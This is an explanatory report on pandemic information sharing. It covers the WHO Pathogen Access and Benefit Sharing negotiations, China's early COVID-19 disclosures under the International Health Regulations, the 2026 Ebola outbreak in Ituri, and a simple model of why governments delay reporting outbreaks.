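COVID-19 showed that a deal covering only influenza was too narrow. The Pandemic Agreement that WHO's members adopted in May 2025 calls for a Pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing (PABS) system covering other pathogens with pandemic potential. The system is meant to give equal weight to sharing pathogens rapidly and sharing the resulting vaccines, drugs and tests fairly. Indonesia was a leading advocate of the system, according to The Jakarta Post's *The pandemic agreement a step forward for equity and solidarity* (2025).

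Negotiators left the details to an annex. Governments cannot sign or ratify the agreement until the annex is finished, and the agreement needs 60 ratifications to take effect. The annex was due at the Assembly in May 2026, but on 1 May the negotiators asked for more time (WHO, 2026). In November, members reaffirmed that they wanted it ready for the Assembly in May 2027 (WHO, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*, 2026).

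The two sides mainly disagree about who must commit first. In *Towards an Operative Pathogen ABS System*, a brief for the South Centre, an intergovernmental think tank of developing countries, Munoz Tellez and Syam (2026) argue that the annex cannot oblige countries to share pathogens while letting companies choose whether to take part. They call for standard contracts that bind every user, benefits outside pandemics as well as during them, and a minimum number of manufacturers to join before countries' obligations begin. Without that minimum, a country could hand over a virus and then find that the companies best able to make a vaccine had never signed.

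Ramakrishnan (2026), in *IGWG6 suspended, EU and other developed countries refused to accept equitable PABS*, blames the European Union and other rich countries for the suspension of talks in March. He writes for Third World Network, which campaigns for developing countries, so this is one side's account. But his report on the September talks, *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (2026), is more detailed and also describes the European position.

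By then, negotiators broadly agreed on what should happen after a country finds a dangerous pathogen, but not on whether any of it would be legally required. The country would assess the risk, notify WHO, and make the material and sequence available through approved laboratories or databases. Each sample and sequence would carry a permanent identifier so that others could trace it.

Many countries, particularly rich ones, want notification within 24 hours of identifying a pathogen. The European Union fears that a country might otherwise find one and not report it because it posed no active risk. Other governments want to assess the risk before they have to notify anyone, since a new virus found in a remote animal population may pose no immediate threat to people. This resembles the disagreement over when the clock starts under the IHR, but here the warning is part of a negotiation about vaccines.

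Combining the two could make warnings worse. Under the IHR, a government must report a possible international emergency whether or not it gets anything in return. If the annex made both notification and sample sharing conditional on benefits, a government that felt cheated over vaccines would have a reason to delay both. Supari's announcement in June 2008 suggests this is a realistic concern. The annex would be safer if the duty to warn stayed unconditional and only the handover of samples and sequences depended on benefits.

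Some rich countries want access to pathogens that could cause a smaller international emergency but will not promise vaccines or drugs if one occurs. A delegate from a developing country told Third World Network that countries like the delegate's own could not accept a duty to share while rich countries opposed early contracts and benefits. Many more governments now hold a position close to Indonesia's in 2007.

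Negotiators must also decide which sequence databases to recognise, and whether people may use them anonymously. Developing countries have a practical reason to want users to register, because a contract cannot bind someone whom nobody can identify. Opponents of registration can point to the Los Alamos database, where access controls kept out scientists who needed the data. But GISAID identifies its users without limiting access to a chosen group. Registration alone would not make companies provide vaccine, so the annex would still need a contract that takes effect when someone downloads a sequence or sells a product made from it.

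### What each side would need in return

Countries where new viruses are likely to appear would need a dependable supply of vaccines and drugs while an outbreak is still small, because a promise that applies only after WHO declares a pandemic emergency does little to help a country prevent one. They would also need a way to see who has their samples and sequences. The PIP Framework already offers this for influenza viruses, and GISAID does much the same for sequences.

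Governments of countries with large vaccine industries would need quick access to viruses on terms settled before an outbreak. Their manufacturers would need to know which viruses the rules cover and what they would owe. In September, many developing countries also wanted a definite scope, while most rich countries preferred an open-ended definition. Manufacturers might agree to contribute more if their competitors had to contribute too, since a voluntary system puts those who join at a disadvantage.

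The United States, which no longer takes part in WHO, has sought specimens from African governments through bilateral deals since late 2025. A bilateral deal can be quicker than an agreement among almost 200 governments, and it can include health funding that a poor country needs now. But each African government then negotiates alone with a much richer one, and may send specimens to American laboratories without any guarantee that its people will get the resulting vaccine, which is the kind of exchange Indonesia objected to in 2006.

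Indonesia continued its boycott even though it had signed a pact with Baxter and stood to receive American and Japanese money. The dispute was also about the system as a whole, so a payment to one country could not settle it. If enough governments made separate deals with the United States, they might weaken their joint position in the PABS talks, because American companies would already have the samples they wanted.

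Withholding a virus gives a country leverage only while others cannot get it elsewhere. In 2016, Brazil's laws on access to biological material slowed the sharing of Zika virus samples with foreign researchers, according to *Application of the Nagoya Protocol to veterinary pathogens*. After the virus spread to Puerto Rico, a US territory, CDC researchers could easily get samples without Brazil's agreement.

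## What did China share, and when, at the start of COVID-19?

China first gave WHO information about a cluster of pneumonia cases in Wuhan on 3 January 2020, after WHO found reports of the cluster online and asked about it. Chinese scientists published the genome of the new coronavirus on 11 and 12 January. On 20 January the authorities confirmed that the virus was spreading between people, and on 30 January WHO declared a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC).

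This was much faster than in the SARS outbreak, when China took almost three months to report anything. But a government laboratory had decoded the genome nine days before anyone published it, according to the Associated Press's *China delayed releasing coronavirus information for days at start of outbreak* (2020). In the same weeks, WHO officials privately complained about how little China was telling them, while WHO publicly praised China's openness.

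The table lists the warnings alongside the work on the genome. Most of the dates come from the Associated Press, a timeline by WHO (2020) and the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response's *COVID-19* (2021), a review prepared for WHO's governing bodies. Accounts sometimes differ by a day, and WHO gives its dates in Geneva time.

| Date | Warnings | Genome |
|---|---|---|
| 27 December | A Wuhan hospital told a district disease control centre about unexplained pneumonia | Vision Medicals, a private company, had pieced together most of the genome |
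| 30 December | Wuhan's health commission sent two urgent notices to hospitals | Shi Zhengli, a coronavirus expert at the Wuhan Institute of Virology, heard about the disease |
| 31 December | WHO learned of the outbreak from public reports, and Wuhan announced 27 cases | – |
| 1–2 January | WHO asked China for information twice | Shi's team decoded the virus |
| 3 January | WHO formally requested verification, and China gave details of 44 cases | – |
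| 5 January | WHO alerted all governments | Two more government laboratories and Zhang Yongzhen's laboratory in Shanghai had the genome |
| 9 January | WHO announced that China had identified a new coronavirus | – |
| 11 January | Chinese media reported the first death | Zhang published the genome |
| 12 January | – | Government laboratories published theirs |
| 13 January | Thailand reported the first confirmed case outside China | WHO published instructions for a laboratory test |
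| 20 January | China confirmed that people were infecting each other | – |
| 22–23 January | WHO's Emergency Committee could not agree, and Wuhan locked down | – |
| 30 January | WHO declared a PHEIC | – |

### How WHO heard about Wuhan

Doctors in Wuhan noticed the disease before any official did. On 24 December, some of them sent a sample to Vision Medicals, a private laboratory, because a pneumonia patient was not responding to the usual treatments. The laboratory found that the virus closely resembled the SARS virus and alerted city officials, who issued notices to hospitals days later.

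The notices leaked online. On the morning of 31 December a Chinese business publication, Finance Sina, reported on one of them, and WHO heard about the outbreak in three ways. Taiwan's disease control agency saw the media reports and emailed WHO asking for more information. ProMED, the outbreak mailing list that had carried rumours of SARS in 2003, published a machine translation of the Finance Sina article, which WHO's news-scanning system picked up. That afternoon Wuhan's health commission published a bulletin about 27 cases, and WHO's office in China saw it and passed it on.

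So WHO knew about the outbreak within a day of the notices. Taiwan sent its question through the IHR reporting system, although it was still not a WHO member. All three routes depended on information that was already public, and none was a notification from China's government to WHO.

A timeline that WHO (2020) published in April 2020 said that Wuhan's health commission had "reported" the cases, which could have led readers to think that China had notified WHO on 31 December. The revised version from June explains that WHO's China office found the statement on the commission's website.

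Meanwhile, the police were making it riskier for doctors to talk. Li Wenliang, an eye doctor in Wuhan, had exchanged messages about the cases in an online chat group on 30 December. On 3 January, the day China briefed WHO, local police reprimanded him for allegedly spreading false statements, according to the Congressional Research Service's *COVID-19 and China* (2020), a chronology for the US Congress. Nine days later he was in hospital with symptoms of the new disease. The IHR let WHO use reports from doctors, but this helps only if doctors are willing to make them.

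China and the United States also spoke directly. On 3 January the head of China's disease control agency, Gao Fu, told his American counterpart, Robert Redfield, about the outbreak, two days before WHO alerted all governments. On 6 January Redfield and the US health secretary, Alex Azar, offered to send American experts to China.

### Did China meet the deadlines?

China had to notify WHO within 24 hours of concluding that the outbreak might be a PHEIC. It would have had to report any case of SARS automatically, but this was a new virus that resembled SARS, so officials could still work through the four questions in Annex 2.

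By 1 January at the latest, they probably should have answered yes to two of them. The outbreak was clearly unusual, because doctors could not identify its cause, and a SARS-like virus was reason to call it serious. Hong Kong and Taiwan had also announced by then that they would screen incoming travellers, which made travel restrictions more likely.

Officials in Beijing could have learned of the outbreak by 31 December, because Wuhan's bulletin was public. The IHR allow 48 hours for a national assessment and then 24 hours to notify WHO, which gave them until 3 January, the day they briefed WHO. On this generous count, China was just in time. If the 72 hours are counted from the hospital's report on 27 December, they ended on 30 December. But the IHR set no deadline in hours for local officials, so the time lost in Wuhan did not clearly put China in breach.

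China also had 24 hours to answer a request for verification, and whether it met that deadline depends on which request counts. WHO asked for information on 1 January and repeated the request on 2 January. The Independent Panel dates the formal request under Article 10 to 3 January, and China replied that day. If the message of 1 January counts, China was about a day late, although an acknowledgement would have been enough to meet the deadline. WHO could have avoided this ambiguity by citing Article 10 in its first message.

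Courts are unlikely to settle these questions. Villarreal wrote in 2022 that no state had ever brought a court case over a failure to meet IHR obligations.

China did worse on follow-up information, for which Article 6 sets no deadline in hours. It gave WHO a second briefing on 11 January and a fuller list of cases on 16 January. But according to the Associated Press, it delayed detailed patient data for at least two weeks after the genome came out.

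WHO staff needed those details to judge how dangerous the disease was and whether patients had caught it from each other. Gauden Galea, WHO's representative in China, told colleagues at an internal meeting that China was giving WHO information "15 minutes before it appears on CCTV", the state television channel. Yet WHO officials thought China was technically meeting its legal obligations. A government could apparently follow the rules and still give WHO little more information than it gave the public.

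### Nine days with the genome

China's National Health Commission, its top medical authority, issued a confidential notice that forbade laboratories to publish anything about the virus without permission. Shi's team had decoded the genome by 2 January, or almost all of it by the Independent Panel's account, but the notice stopped the team from publishing it or warning others about the possible danger.

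Commission officials later said the order was meant to prevent an accidental release of an unknown pathogen and to have four state laboratories examine it at the same time, so that the results would be consistent. The risk of a release is a good reason to control who handles samples, but not to withhold a sequence, since publishing one can't cause a release.

The second reason, the wish for consistent results, is stronger. In 2003 China's disease control centre blamed SARS on the wrong organism, and its mistake held back scientists who were closer to the answer. Waiting a few days for several laboratories to agree was sensible. But three government laboratories and Zhang's had decoded the virus by 5 January, so this reason does not explain why the government waited another week.

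The Associated Press blames tight control of information and competition within China's public health system. The events of 11 and 12 January support this explanation. Zhang's complete sequence had been in GenBank, the public database, since 5 January, but outsiders could not see it. On 11 January he published it on virological.org, a website where researchers share findings about viruses. The next day, China's disease control centre, the Wuhan Institute of Virology and the Chinese Academy of Medical Sciences published their own sequences. They could hardly have done so that quickly unless they had already finished the work.

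China's official version gives the government more credit. *The impact of Public Health Emergency (PHE) on the news dissemination strength* summarises *Fighting COVID-19: China in Action*, a white paper from the State Council, China's cabinet. According to that summary, the National Health Commission shared the genome with WHO on 12 January, and GISAID published it. This describes the official release, but Zhang's sequence was already public online. WHO says it received the sequences on 11 January, and it repeatedly thanked China's government for sharing them "immediately".

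The delay mattered because laboratories use a virus's sequence to design tests for it. WHO published its first test instructions on 13 January, two days after Zhang released the sequence. Airport officials in Thailand had already stopped a woman with a fever who had flown from Wuhan on 8 January. Scientists at Chulalongkorn University soon worked out that she had a new coronavirus, though they had no Chinese sequence to compare it with. If Zhang's sequence had been public on 5 January and the test instructions had again taken two days, laboratories abroad might have had them before she boarded her flight.

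The IHR call for governments to send laboratory results where possible, though they did not require China to publish the genome. The discovery that Wuhan's patients had a new relative of the SARS virus was an important result. WHO did not announce that China had identified a new coronavirus until 9 January, a week after Shi's laboratory knew. On 2 January, China could have told other governments what kind of disease to prepare for without sharing the sequence.

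China had been much quicker in 2013, when it published the H7N9 sequences on the day it notified WHO. One possible reason is that influenza already had a system for sharing, with a national centre used to sharing viruses and a database whose terms China accepted. There was no such system for a new coronavirus, and several laboratories were competing to describe it. The political climate had also changed between 2013 and 2020, so the influenza system may not explain the difference.

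### Was it spreading between people?

By the end of December there were signs that the virus passed from person to person. Much of the early investigation focused on the Huanan seafood market, where many of the first patients had been. But one woman who had visited the market fell ill, and so did her husband and son, who had not. Two later studies linked only 55% to 66% of the early confirmed cases to the market. In early January, Zhang warned the National Health Commission that the virus was "likely infectious".

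The Chinese disease control centre raised its emergency level to the second highest, but had no authority to alert the public. On 14 January, WHO said at a press briefing that limited spread between people was "certainly possible". On Twitter, it relayed China's preliminary finding that there was "no clear evidence" of spread between people. Both statements were accurate, but the second was easier to misread as reassurance, especially for someone who did not know that WHO staff considered China's information inadequate.

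On 19 January, WHO's regional office reported limited spread between people. The next day, Chinese health experts confirmed on national television that the virus was spreading between people and had infected health workers. The government locked down Wuhan on 23 January. Until then, residents had faced few restrictions on movement and were travelling widely in China and abroad, according to the Panel's companion report, *How an outbreak became a pandemic* (2021).

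The Independent Panel thinks WHO could have told countries to assume, as a precaution, that the virus spread between people. It argues that this should be the starting assumption for any new respiratory pathogen of this type, unless the evidence suggests otherwise. WHO instead followed its established practice of advising on the balance of existing evidence, although it did recommend protective measures for health workers.

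The Panel's rule would have worked well for COVID-19 and SARS. It would have been less useful for H7N9, which infected people without causing a pandemic. If WHO assumed each time that a disease was spreading between people, some governments would impose travel bans that turned out to be unnecessary, which would give countries another reason to report late. As a compromise, WHO could tell hospitals to act as if a disease is spreading between people while saying openly that nobody yet knows whether it is. This would protect staff and cost much less than closing borders.

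### Private frustration, public praise

WHO thanked China repeatedly in January and called its commitment to transparency "very impressive, and beyond words". WHO officials complained in internal meetings that China was stalling. Michael Ryan, who ran WHO's emergencies programme, said it was time to "shift gears" and press for more information. He also predicted that people would blame WHO if something went wrong.

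The Associated Press based this account on recordings of the meetings, internal documents and dozens of interviews. To protect its sources, it would not give WHO audio or transcripts, and the officials it named declined to answer questions without that material. Outsiders cannot check the quotations in context. WHO replied that its staff had held "frank and forthright conversations with governments at all levels", which could be true even if they were frank only in private.

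The recordings show WHO officials trying to get information that China was slow to provide. They support neither President Trump's accusation that WHO colluded with China to hide the outbreak nor President Xi Jinping's claim that China had always informed WHO in a timely way.

The Associated Press thought WHO most likely praised China to persuade it to share more. WHO could not insist on access, and an insulted government could have stopped cooperating. WHO did get some access. On 15 January China agreed to a visit to Wuhan, which took place on 20 and 21 January. The Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, met Xi in Beijing on 28 January, and the two agreed that an international team should come. Its advance party received final approval on 9 February, and the full mission began work on 16 February.

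Nobody can know whether criticism would have produced results sooner. In 2003, China let WHO's experts into Guangdong on the day WHO advised against travel there, but WHO could judge SARS from patients in other places. In mid-January 2020, only Thailand and Japan had reported cases outside China, so WHO would have had little independent evidence to support its side in an open quarrel.

Another reason was to avoid endangering Chinese scientists, a serious concern when the police were reprimanding doctors and the government was forbidding laboratories to publish. But WHO could reasonably have praised the scientists for decoding the genome so fast without thanking the government for releasing it "immediately".

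Ryan also wanted WHO to do its own analysis of the outbreak, which he called the best way to "protect China". Otherwise, he said, other countries would doubt the official account and "take action accordingly". His argument was partly a way to persuade China that openness was in its interest. But other governments also had an interest in knowing that WHO lacked the data it needed, even if this led some to introduce restrictions.

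WHO could have protected its relationship with China without praising it so highly. For example, it could have published a short weekly notice listing what it had requested from each country with cases and what it had received. This would have let other governments judge how much to trust the figures. China might still have objected, but a neutral, factual list would have been harder to portray as an accusation.

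The praise also damaged WHO. On 30 January, when WHO declared the emergency, Tedros said people should have expressed "respect and gratitude" to China, and did not mention his staff's difficulties. When WHO's private complaints came out in June 2020, the US had just cut ties with it. The accusation that WHO had colluded with China was wrong on the available evidence, but months of public gratitude had made it easier to believe.

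### A week lost to a split committee

The Emergency Committee, 15 independent experts from around the world, met on 22 January but had too little information to reach a conclusion. It met again the next day and split evenly. Several members still wanted more information and objected to having to choose between declaring an emergency and doing nothing, since the rules offered no intermediate alert. Tedros accepted the committee's advice not to declare a PHEIC, because its members could not agree that there was one.

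China's slowness in sharing patient data probably contributed to this outcome. A detailed list of who had infected whom would have helped unsure members, although some might still have thought the event was too local. Tedros could have declared a PHEIC against the committee's advice.

When the committee met again on 30 January, 18 countries outside China had reported a total of 98 cases and no deaths. In four of them, including the United States and Germany, the virus had spread from person to person. This time the committee advised that the outbreak was a PHEIC, and Tedros declared one the same day. The Independent Panel concluded that the outbreak had probably met the criteria by 22 January.

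Eight more days probably would not have changed much, because most governments did little when the declaration came. The Panel called February 2020 a "lost month". Many countries did not act forcefully until March, when WHO described COVID-19 as a pandemic and their own hospitals were filling up. The Panel suggests that governments did not understand the threat, and that waiting seemed easier than acting while they were uncertain.

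The United States did act quickly on travel. On 31 January Trump suspended entry for most foreigners who had been in mainland China in the previous 14 days, although the committee had recommended no travel restrictions the day before. China's leaders could see this as evidence that reporting an outbreak leads to travel bans. Hong Kong and Taiwan, which SARS had hit hard, announced screening by 1 January, long before any formal alert.

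### What could earlier action have saved?

The outbreak grew 100- to 200-fold between 2 and 30 January, according to data that China's disease control centre compiled afterwards and the Associated Press reported. At a steady rate, cases would have doubled about every four days.

This gives a rough idea of how much the delays mattered. In the nine days between Shi's team decoding the virus and Zhang publishing the genome, the outbreak would have grown four- to fivefold. If China had locked down Wuhan a week earlier, on 16 January, the outbreak would have been about 70% smaller when the lockdown began, and if it had done so two weeks earlier, about 90% smaller.

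These figures assume steady growth, but growth probably varied, particularly after Wuhan locked down. They count only cases that doctors eventually identified, and many people had mild infections or no symptoms. They also assume that people would have accepted a drastic lockdown when officials knew of only a few dozen patients, and that it would have worked as well as the real one did.

An earlier warning would have helped less than an earlier lockdown, because governments still have to act on a warning. A smaller outbreak in Wuhan would have sent fewer infected travellers abroad and given other countries more time, but judging by their response in February 2020, many would not have used it. The 24-hour deadlines still matter because outbreaks grow quickly. With cases doubling every four days, an outbreak becomes three or four times as large if a government takes a week to assess it before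 notifying WHO.

### The Independent Panel's findings and China's defence

The Independent Panel, which first met in September 2020, concluded in January 2021 that local and national authorities in China could have applied public health measures "more forcefully" at the start of 2020, according to The Week's *Independent panel slams China and WHO over Covid-19 response*. The panel also criticised WHO for acting too slowly. By the time of its *Second report on progress* (2021), it had reviewed hundreds of documents and carried out almost 100 interviews.

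In its main report in May, the Panel focused more on how the system worked. It praised the Wuhan doctors for noticing the disease and raising the alarm, and stressed that it did not intend to assign blame. It concluded that the alert system was too slow for a fast-moving respiratory virus, and that the IHR constrained rapid action more than they helped it. In the days after 31 December, news of the outbreak spread online almost instantly, while the formal process moved step by step through requests, confidentiality rules and thresholds.

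The Panel relied partly on what governments chose to submit and what people in China were willing to say in interviews. It also had a reason to emphasise rules, since governments can amend a treaty more easily than they can change how another country controls information. Its explanation still fits the evidence on deadlines, because China could wait for days at several stages without clearly breaking a rule.

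But the IHR did not prevent China from doing more. Chinese officials could have consulted WHO in confidence on 30 December. Chinese authorities also chose to issue the order to laboratories and to reprimand Li Wenliang. Better rules might have made these choices harder to defend, but would not necessarily have stopped them.

A later study of the Panel's chronology reached a similar view of the treaty. In a press release, *Analysis of COVID-19 Chronology Points to Need for Urgent IHR reforms* (2021), lead author Sudhvir Singh said that the IHR duties were not precise enough and that losing "even a few hours or days" could be deadly. His co-author Alexandra Phelan added that most attention had gone to the country where an outbreak begins. They wanted all countries to assess their own risk immediately, and WHO to be able to investigate rapidly.

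China defends its response in the white paper by citing the hospital's report on 27 December, the public notice on 31 December, which advised people to wear masks and avoid crowded indoor places, and the sharing of the genome. All three happened, and the notice was more useful than anything the government told the public in Guangdong in the first weeks of SARS. China's supporters can also point out that many other governments, including the American one, took weeks or months to respond to a virus they already knew about.

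That comparison is a fair criticism of other governments, but it does not excuse China's delay in sharing what it knew. The Congressional Research Service found little sign in the public record that China's top leaders treated containment as a high priority before 20 January. After that, they acted aggressively. In February, a WHO-China mission credited the lockdown and other measures with rapidly reducing transmission.

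### Requests after the declaration

When Tedros met Xi on 28 January, he asked China to share biological material, and the two also discussed further data sharing and studies of how severe and contagious the virus was. Laboratories around the world already had the genome, so they could make tests and start work on vaccines. But the samples and patient records were still in China, and WHO had no legal right to either, so it still needed China's agreement to get them.

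The mission that began on 16 February had 25 members, including experts from China, Russia, the United States and Japan. They visited Beijing, Guangdong, Sichuan and Wuhan. China admitted these foreign specialists, including some from countries it distrusted, more than six weeks after WHO first asked it for information. A separate WHO mission reported in March 2021 on where the virus came from. When the Independent Panel published its main report two months later, scientists still did not know which animal, if any, had passed the virus from bats to people.

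WHO published fewer reports about outbreaks in China in the following years. Weets, Carlson and colleagues (2024), in *The WHO Disease Outbreak News during the Covid-19 pandemic*, counted only eight notices specific to China between 2020 and 2023, three of them about influenza A. Influenza in China had previously been the most common subject of these notices. Weets and colleagues suggest that COVID-19 made it harder to tell which virus was causing flu-like illness, so the fall does not necessarily mean that China was hiding cases. WHO also published notices of human infections in China with two bird influenza subtypes, H10N3 in 2021 and H3N8 in 2022. Weets and colleagues take these as a sign that China was still reporting new influenza viruses as the IHR require.

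## Why do governments report outbreaks late, and has the treaty helped?

Many reports come late because doctors mistake a rare disease for a familiar one, so the government does not yet know it has anything to report. Sometimes local officials keep the news from the capital, or the capital keeps it from the world, often for fear of losing trade and visitors. Outbreaks have come to light faster since the 1990s, but nobody can say how much of this is due to the IHR, because the internet, better laboratories and the shock of SARS came around the same time.

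### Where the news gets stuck

Dangerous infections often begin with a fever or a cough, which clinics see every day. In Saudi Arabia, about three months passed between the first MERS patient's visit to a doctor and the public announcement of the disease, because laboratories had no definitive diagnosis. Guinea's government took several months to recognise Ebola in 2014, and in that time the virus reached the capital, Conakry. The IHR's 24-hour deadline does not shorten such delays, because the 24 hours have not yet begun.

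In *Global Capacity for Emerging Infectious Disease Detection, 1996–2014* (2016), Kluberg, Mekaru and colleagues estimated when each of 347 outbreaks reported by WHO began, was discovered and became public. The median outbreak took 20 days to discover and 32 days to become public. Plans for stopping an influenza pandemic at its source have assumed that officials recognise spread between people within about three weeks of the first case, so a typical delay would leave almost no margin.

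Local officials can add to the delay even when health workers have recognised an outbreak. *The barriers and enablers of outbreak reporting in the Asia-Pacific region* draws on a survey and interviews of field epidemiologists, who investigate outbreaks on the spot. One had investigated cholera in a municipality that did not want to declare an outbreak because it depended on tourists. Another wrote that politicians and heads of office resisted declaring outbreaks because doing so would affect their credibility. Some staff also needed their superiors' permission to write a report. These individual accounts show that such motives exist, but not how often they delay a report.

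The IHR bind national governments, which rely on mayors and provincial officials to report outbreaks to them. A government that punishes officials for having an outbreak in their area gives them a reason to hide the next one. Punishing only concealment would work better, but the public often wants someone to blame for the outbreak itself.

Concealment by national governments is harder to measure, because outsiders rarely know when a government learned of an outbreak. Kluberg and colleagues grouped outbreaks by how democratic the country's government was. In the least democratic group, the median outbreak was detected after 10 days but became public only after 32.5. In the most democratic group, it was detected after 17 days and became public after 23. The least democratic countries therefore seem to have detected outbreaks sooner but announced them later, which would fit governments concealing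 what they knew.

Slow laboratory confirmation could produce the same pattern. Subtracting one median from another also gives only a crude estimate of a delay, and Kluberg and colleagues saw no clear trend across their four groups.

Late detection and concealment can also have the same cause. Laxminarayan and Malani (2009) point out that the prospect of trade and travel sanctions discourages a country from looking for outbreaks, as well as from reporting them. A health ministry that never pays for a provincial laboratory will have little to hide. It will also miss no reporting deadline, because the deadline runs from an assessment it cannot make. The IHR require countries to build up their surveillance, but when a poor country fails to do so, outsiders would struggle to tell whether it lacked the money or chose not to.

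### Ebola in Ituri, 2026

The Ebola epidemic in the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC) is a recent case in which most of the delay came before anyone had identified the disease. On 5 May 2026, WHO received an alert about an unknown illness in Mongbwalu, a gold-mining area in the north-eastern province of Ituri, where four health workers had died within four days (WHO, 2026). The alert began when WHO's country office noticed reports of the deaths on social media, not with a formal notification from the government.

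A rapid response team investigated on 13 May. Two days later the national laboratory in Kinshasa identified the Bundibugyo virus, a rare cause of Ebola disease with no approved vaccine, and the government declared an outbreak the same day. By then health officials had counted 246 suspected cases and 80 deaths.

The earliest patient known at that time, a health worker, had developed symptoms on 24 April. WHO wrote of a "four-week detection gap", although its own dates are about three weeks apart. The true gap was much longer. On 10 August, WHO's regional director for Africa, Mohamed Yakub Janabi, said that genetic sequencing put the start of the outbreak in February (Bagalwa and Banchereau, 2026, *WHO says Congo's fast-moving Ebola outbreak started months before it was declared*). He added that some early cases had been wrongly attributed to diseases such as malaria and typhoid.

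People in Mongbwalu noticed that something was wrong before WHO did. *Congo's Ebola Epidemic May Have Gone Undetected for Months*, from the German broadcaster DW, cites a Red Cross report dated 16 May that described widespread fear there after a series of deaths since 30 March. Nobody has confirmed that the Bundibugyo virus caused those deaths. But under the IHR, local health workers are supposed to report unexpected deaths upward immediately, whatever the cause, and either they did not or their reports had no effect.

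Testing also caused delay. A provincial laboratory first examined 20 samples with the standard Ebola test, which was designed for the more common virus, and all were negative. Staff then had to send samples to Kinshasa while fighting restricted transport in the province. A negative result from the wrong test can be worse than no result, because it gives officials a reason to look for another explanation.

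The government did not need to identify the virus before notifying WHO. Annex 2 requires notification when an event meets two of its criteria, and an unknown illness that kills four health workers in four days is both serious and unusual. According to WHO's first report, which covers events up to 16 May, its staff were still following up with the National IHR Focal Points in the DRC and Uganda on the official notification. The formal procedure seems to have lagged behind what WHO already knew.

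WHO's reports contain no sign that the government in Kinshasa hid the outbreak. The Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention, the African Union's health agency, criticised the delay but said it happened because health workers did not suspect Ebola.

Uganda was quicker. A man who had travelled from the DRC entered a private hospital there on 11 May and died on 14 May, and the health ministry confirmed the virus the next day. WHO also moved faster than it had over COVID-19, when a split committee delayed its decision by a week. Tedros declared the outbreak a PHEIC on 16 May. According to Health Policy Watch's *Ebola outbreak is a deadly regional threat*, this was the first time a Director-General had declared an emergency before convening the Emergency Committee, which then agreed with him.

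The speed in May did not make up for the months before, and the virus was still spreading widely in the DRC on 17 November, according to WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026). Late detection was still a problem, and 452 of the 720 deaths reported in the previous three weeks had occurred outside treatment centres. Rules on notifying WHO could not have kept patients from avoiding care, which many did because of poor security and a lack of trust.

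### What a government gains and loses by reporting

When a government does know about an outbreak, it has to weigh the help it might get against the trade it might lose. The following model is our own simplified illustration, with invented numbers. It has four quantities:

- *B* is the value of the help that a country receives if it reports, such as vaccines, money and experts.
- *T* is what the country loses in trade and travel once others know about the outbreak.
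- *R* is the extra penalty for being caught concealing it, such as a loss of trust.
- *q* is the probability that concealment fails.

A government that reports gets *B* and loses *T*. If it conceals the outbreak and nobody finds out, it gains and loses nothing. If somebody does find out, it loses *T* and *R* and gets no help, so the expected cost of concealment is *q*(*T* + *R*). Reporting is therefore at least as good as concealment if

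*B* − *T* ≥ −*q*(*T* + *R*), which is the same as *B* + *qR* ≥ (1 − *q*)*T*.

The left side of the second version is the help plus the expected penalty the government avoids by reporting. The right side is the trade loss it could expect to escape by keeping quiet. Solving for *q* gives a threshold of (*T* − *B*) / (*T* + *R*). If trade losses are 100, help is worth 20 and the penalty is 30, the threshold is 80/130, so the government reports only if it thinks the chance of exposure is at least about 62%.

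The table shows what happens if outsiders improve one of these terms by 30.

| Situation | *T* | *B* | *R* | Chance of exposure needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 | 20 | 30 | 62% |
| More help | 100 | 50 | 30 | 38% |
| Smaller trade losses | 70 | 20 | 30 | 50% |
| Larger penalty | 100 | 20 | 60 | 50% |

Extra help does the most to encourage reporting because, in principle, a government that reports is certain to receive it. A larger penalty for concealment matters only if the outbreak is exposed. Smaller trade losses reduce what a government loses by reporting, but also what it loses if someone else exposes the outbreak. In practice, help is often uncertain, and governments give it less weight if they expect it to be slow or small.

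The threshold also depends on how far ahead officials look. If a secret has a 10% chance of coming out each week, it has a 27% chance of coming out within three weeks and a 65% chance within ten. A minister who cares only about a three-week holiday season would conceal the outbreak, while one who worries about the next ten weeks would report it. This may explain why so many governments delay their reports but few try to hide an outbreak permanently.

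China's behaviour during SARS fits the model reasonably well. The health ministry told WHO about the outbreak only when rumours had made it almost certain to become public, and it raised its case count for Beijing only after Jiang Yanyong's letter.

The model assumes that a country avoids restrictions by staying silent, which is not always true. Suppose trading partners who suspect an outbreak impose losses of 30 on a country that has reported nothing. Silence would then save the government only 70, and the threshold would fall from 62% to 50%. Malani and Laxminarayan reached a similar conclusion with a signalling model, in which other countries draw inferences from official reports but know that a government may be hiding something. Sanctions that follow a report discourage honesty, but sanctions against countries that might have an undetected outbreak can encourage it. However, countries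 with no outbreak also come under suspicion.

A model of a one-off choice also leaves out reputation. *Reporting Infectious Diseases Truthfully to Reduce Public Psychological Panic* (He, 2023) extended an earlier single-round game to an endlessly repeated one and found that a country was more willing to report truthfully. In our model, this would mean a larger *R*, because partners who have been deceived once may impose harsher restrictions next time. The paper also included the effects of public panic and test accuracy, which our model ignores.

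None of these models predicts what a particular government will do. Ministers do not know *q*, and the person who decides may care more about keeping their job than about national income. The most important omission is that an outbreak usually grows while a government waits. Including the lives saved by early action in *B* would make reporting look better, but only to a government that could not take the same action in secret.

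### How other countries treat those that report

The health rules were supposed to keep trade losses small. *Policy challenges in the provision of COVID-19 border screening* traces the problem to the first international sanitary conference in 1851, which tried to protect against cholera while keeping trade open. Under what Fidler calls the "classical regime", states told each other about disease and limited the health measures that harmed trade. A country that gave early warning could expect milder restrictions in return. Article 43 of the IHR still contains this promise, but nobody can enforce it.

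When cholera returned to South America in 1991 after about a century, Peru reported its epidemic as the treaty required, but other countries still restricted imports of its fish and other food. A widely quoted estimate puts Peru's losses in trade and tourism at about $770 million. When India reported pneumonic plague in the city of Surat in September 1994, airlines suspended flights and several governments stopped travellers or goods. Fewer than 60 people died, but common estimates of the economic damage approach $2 billion. Part of that damage arose within India, because hundreds of thousands of people fled Surat and businesses there closed.

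South Africa's report of the Omicron variant of COVID-19 is the clearest modern example of a country facing travel bans after reporting an outbreak. Scientists in South Africa and Botswana noticed an unusual cluster of mutations in November 2021, and South Africa told WHO on 24 November. The next day, Britain announced that it would suspend flights from six southern African countries. On 26 November, WHO named the variant and the United States announced a ban on most travellers from eight countries in the region, some of which had not reported a case. The American ban did not cover Hong Kong, Belgium or Israel, which had also found Omicron by then. Dutch laboratories later found the variant in samples taken before South Africa's announcement.

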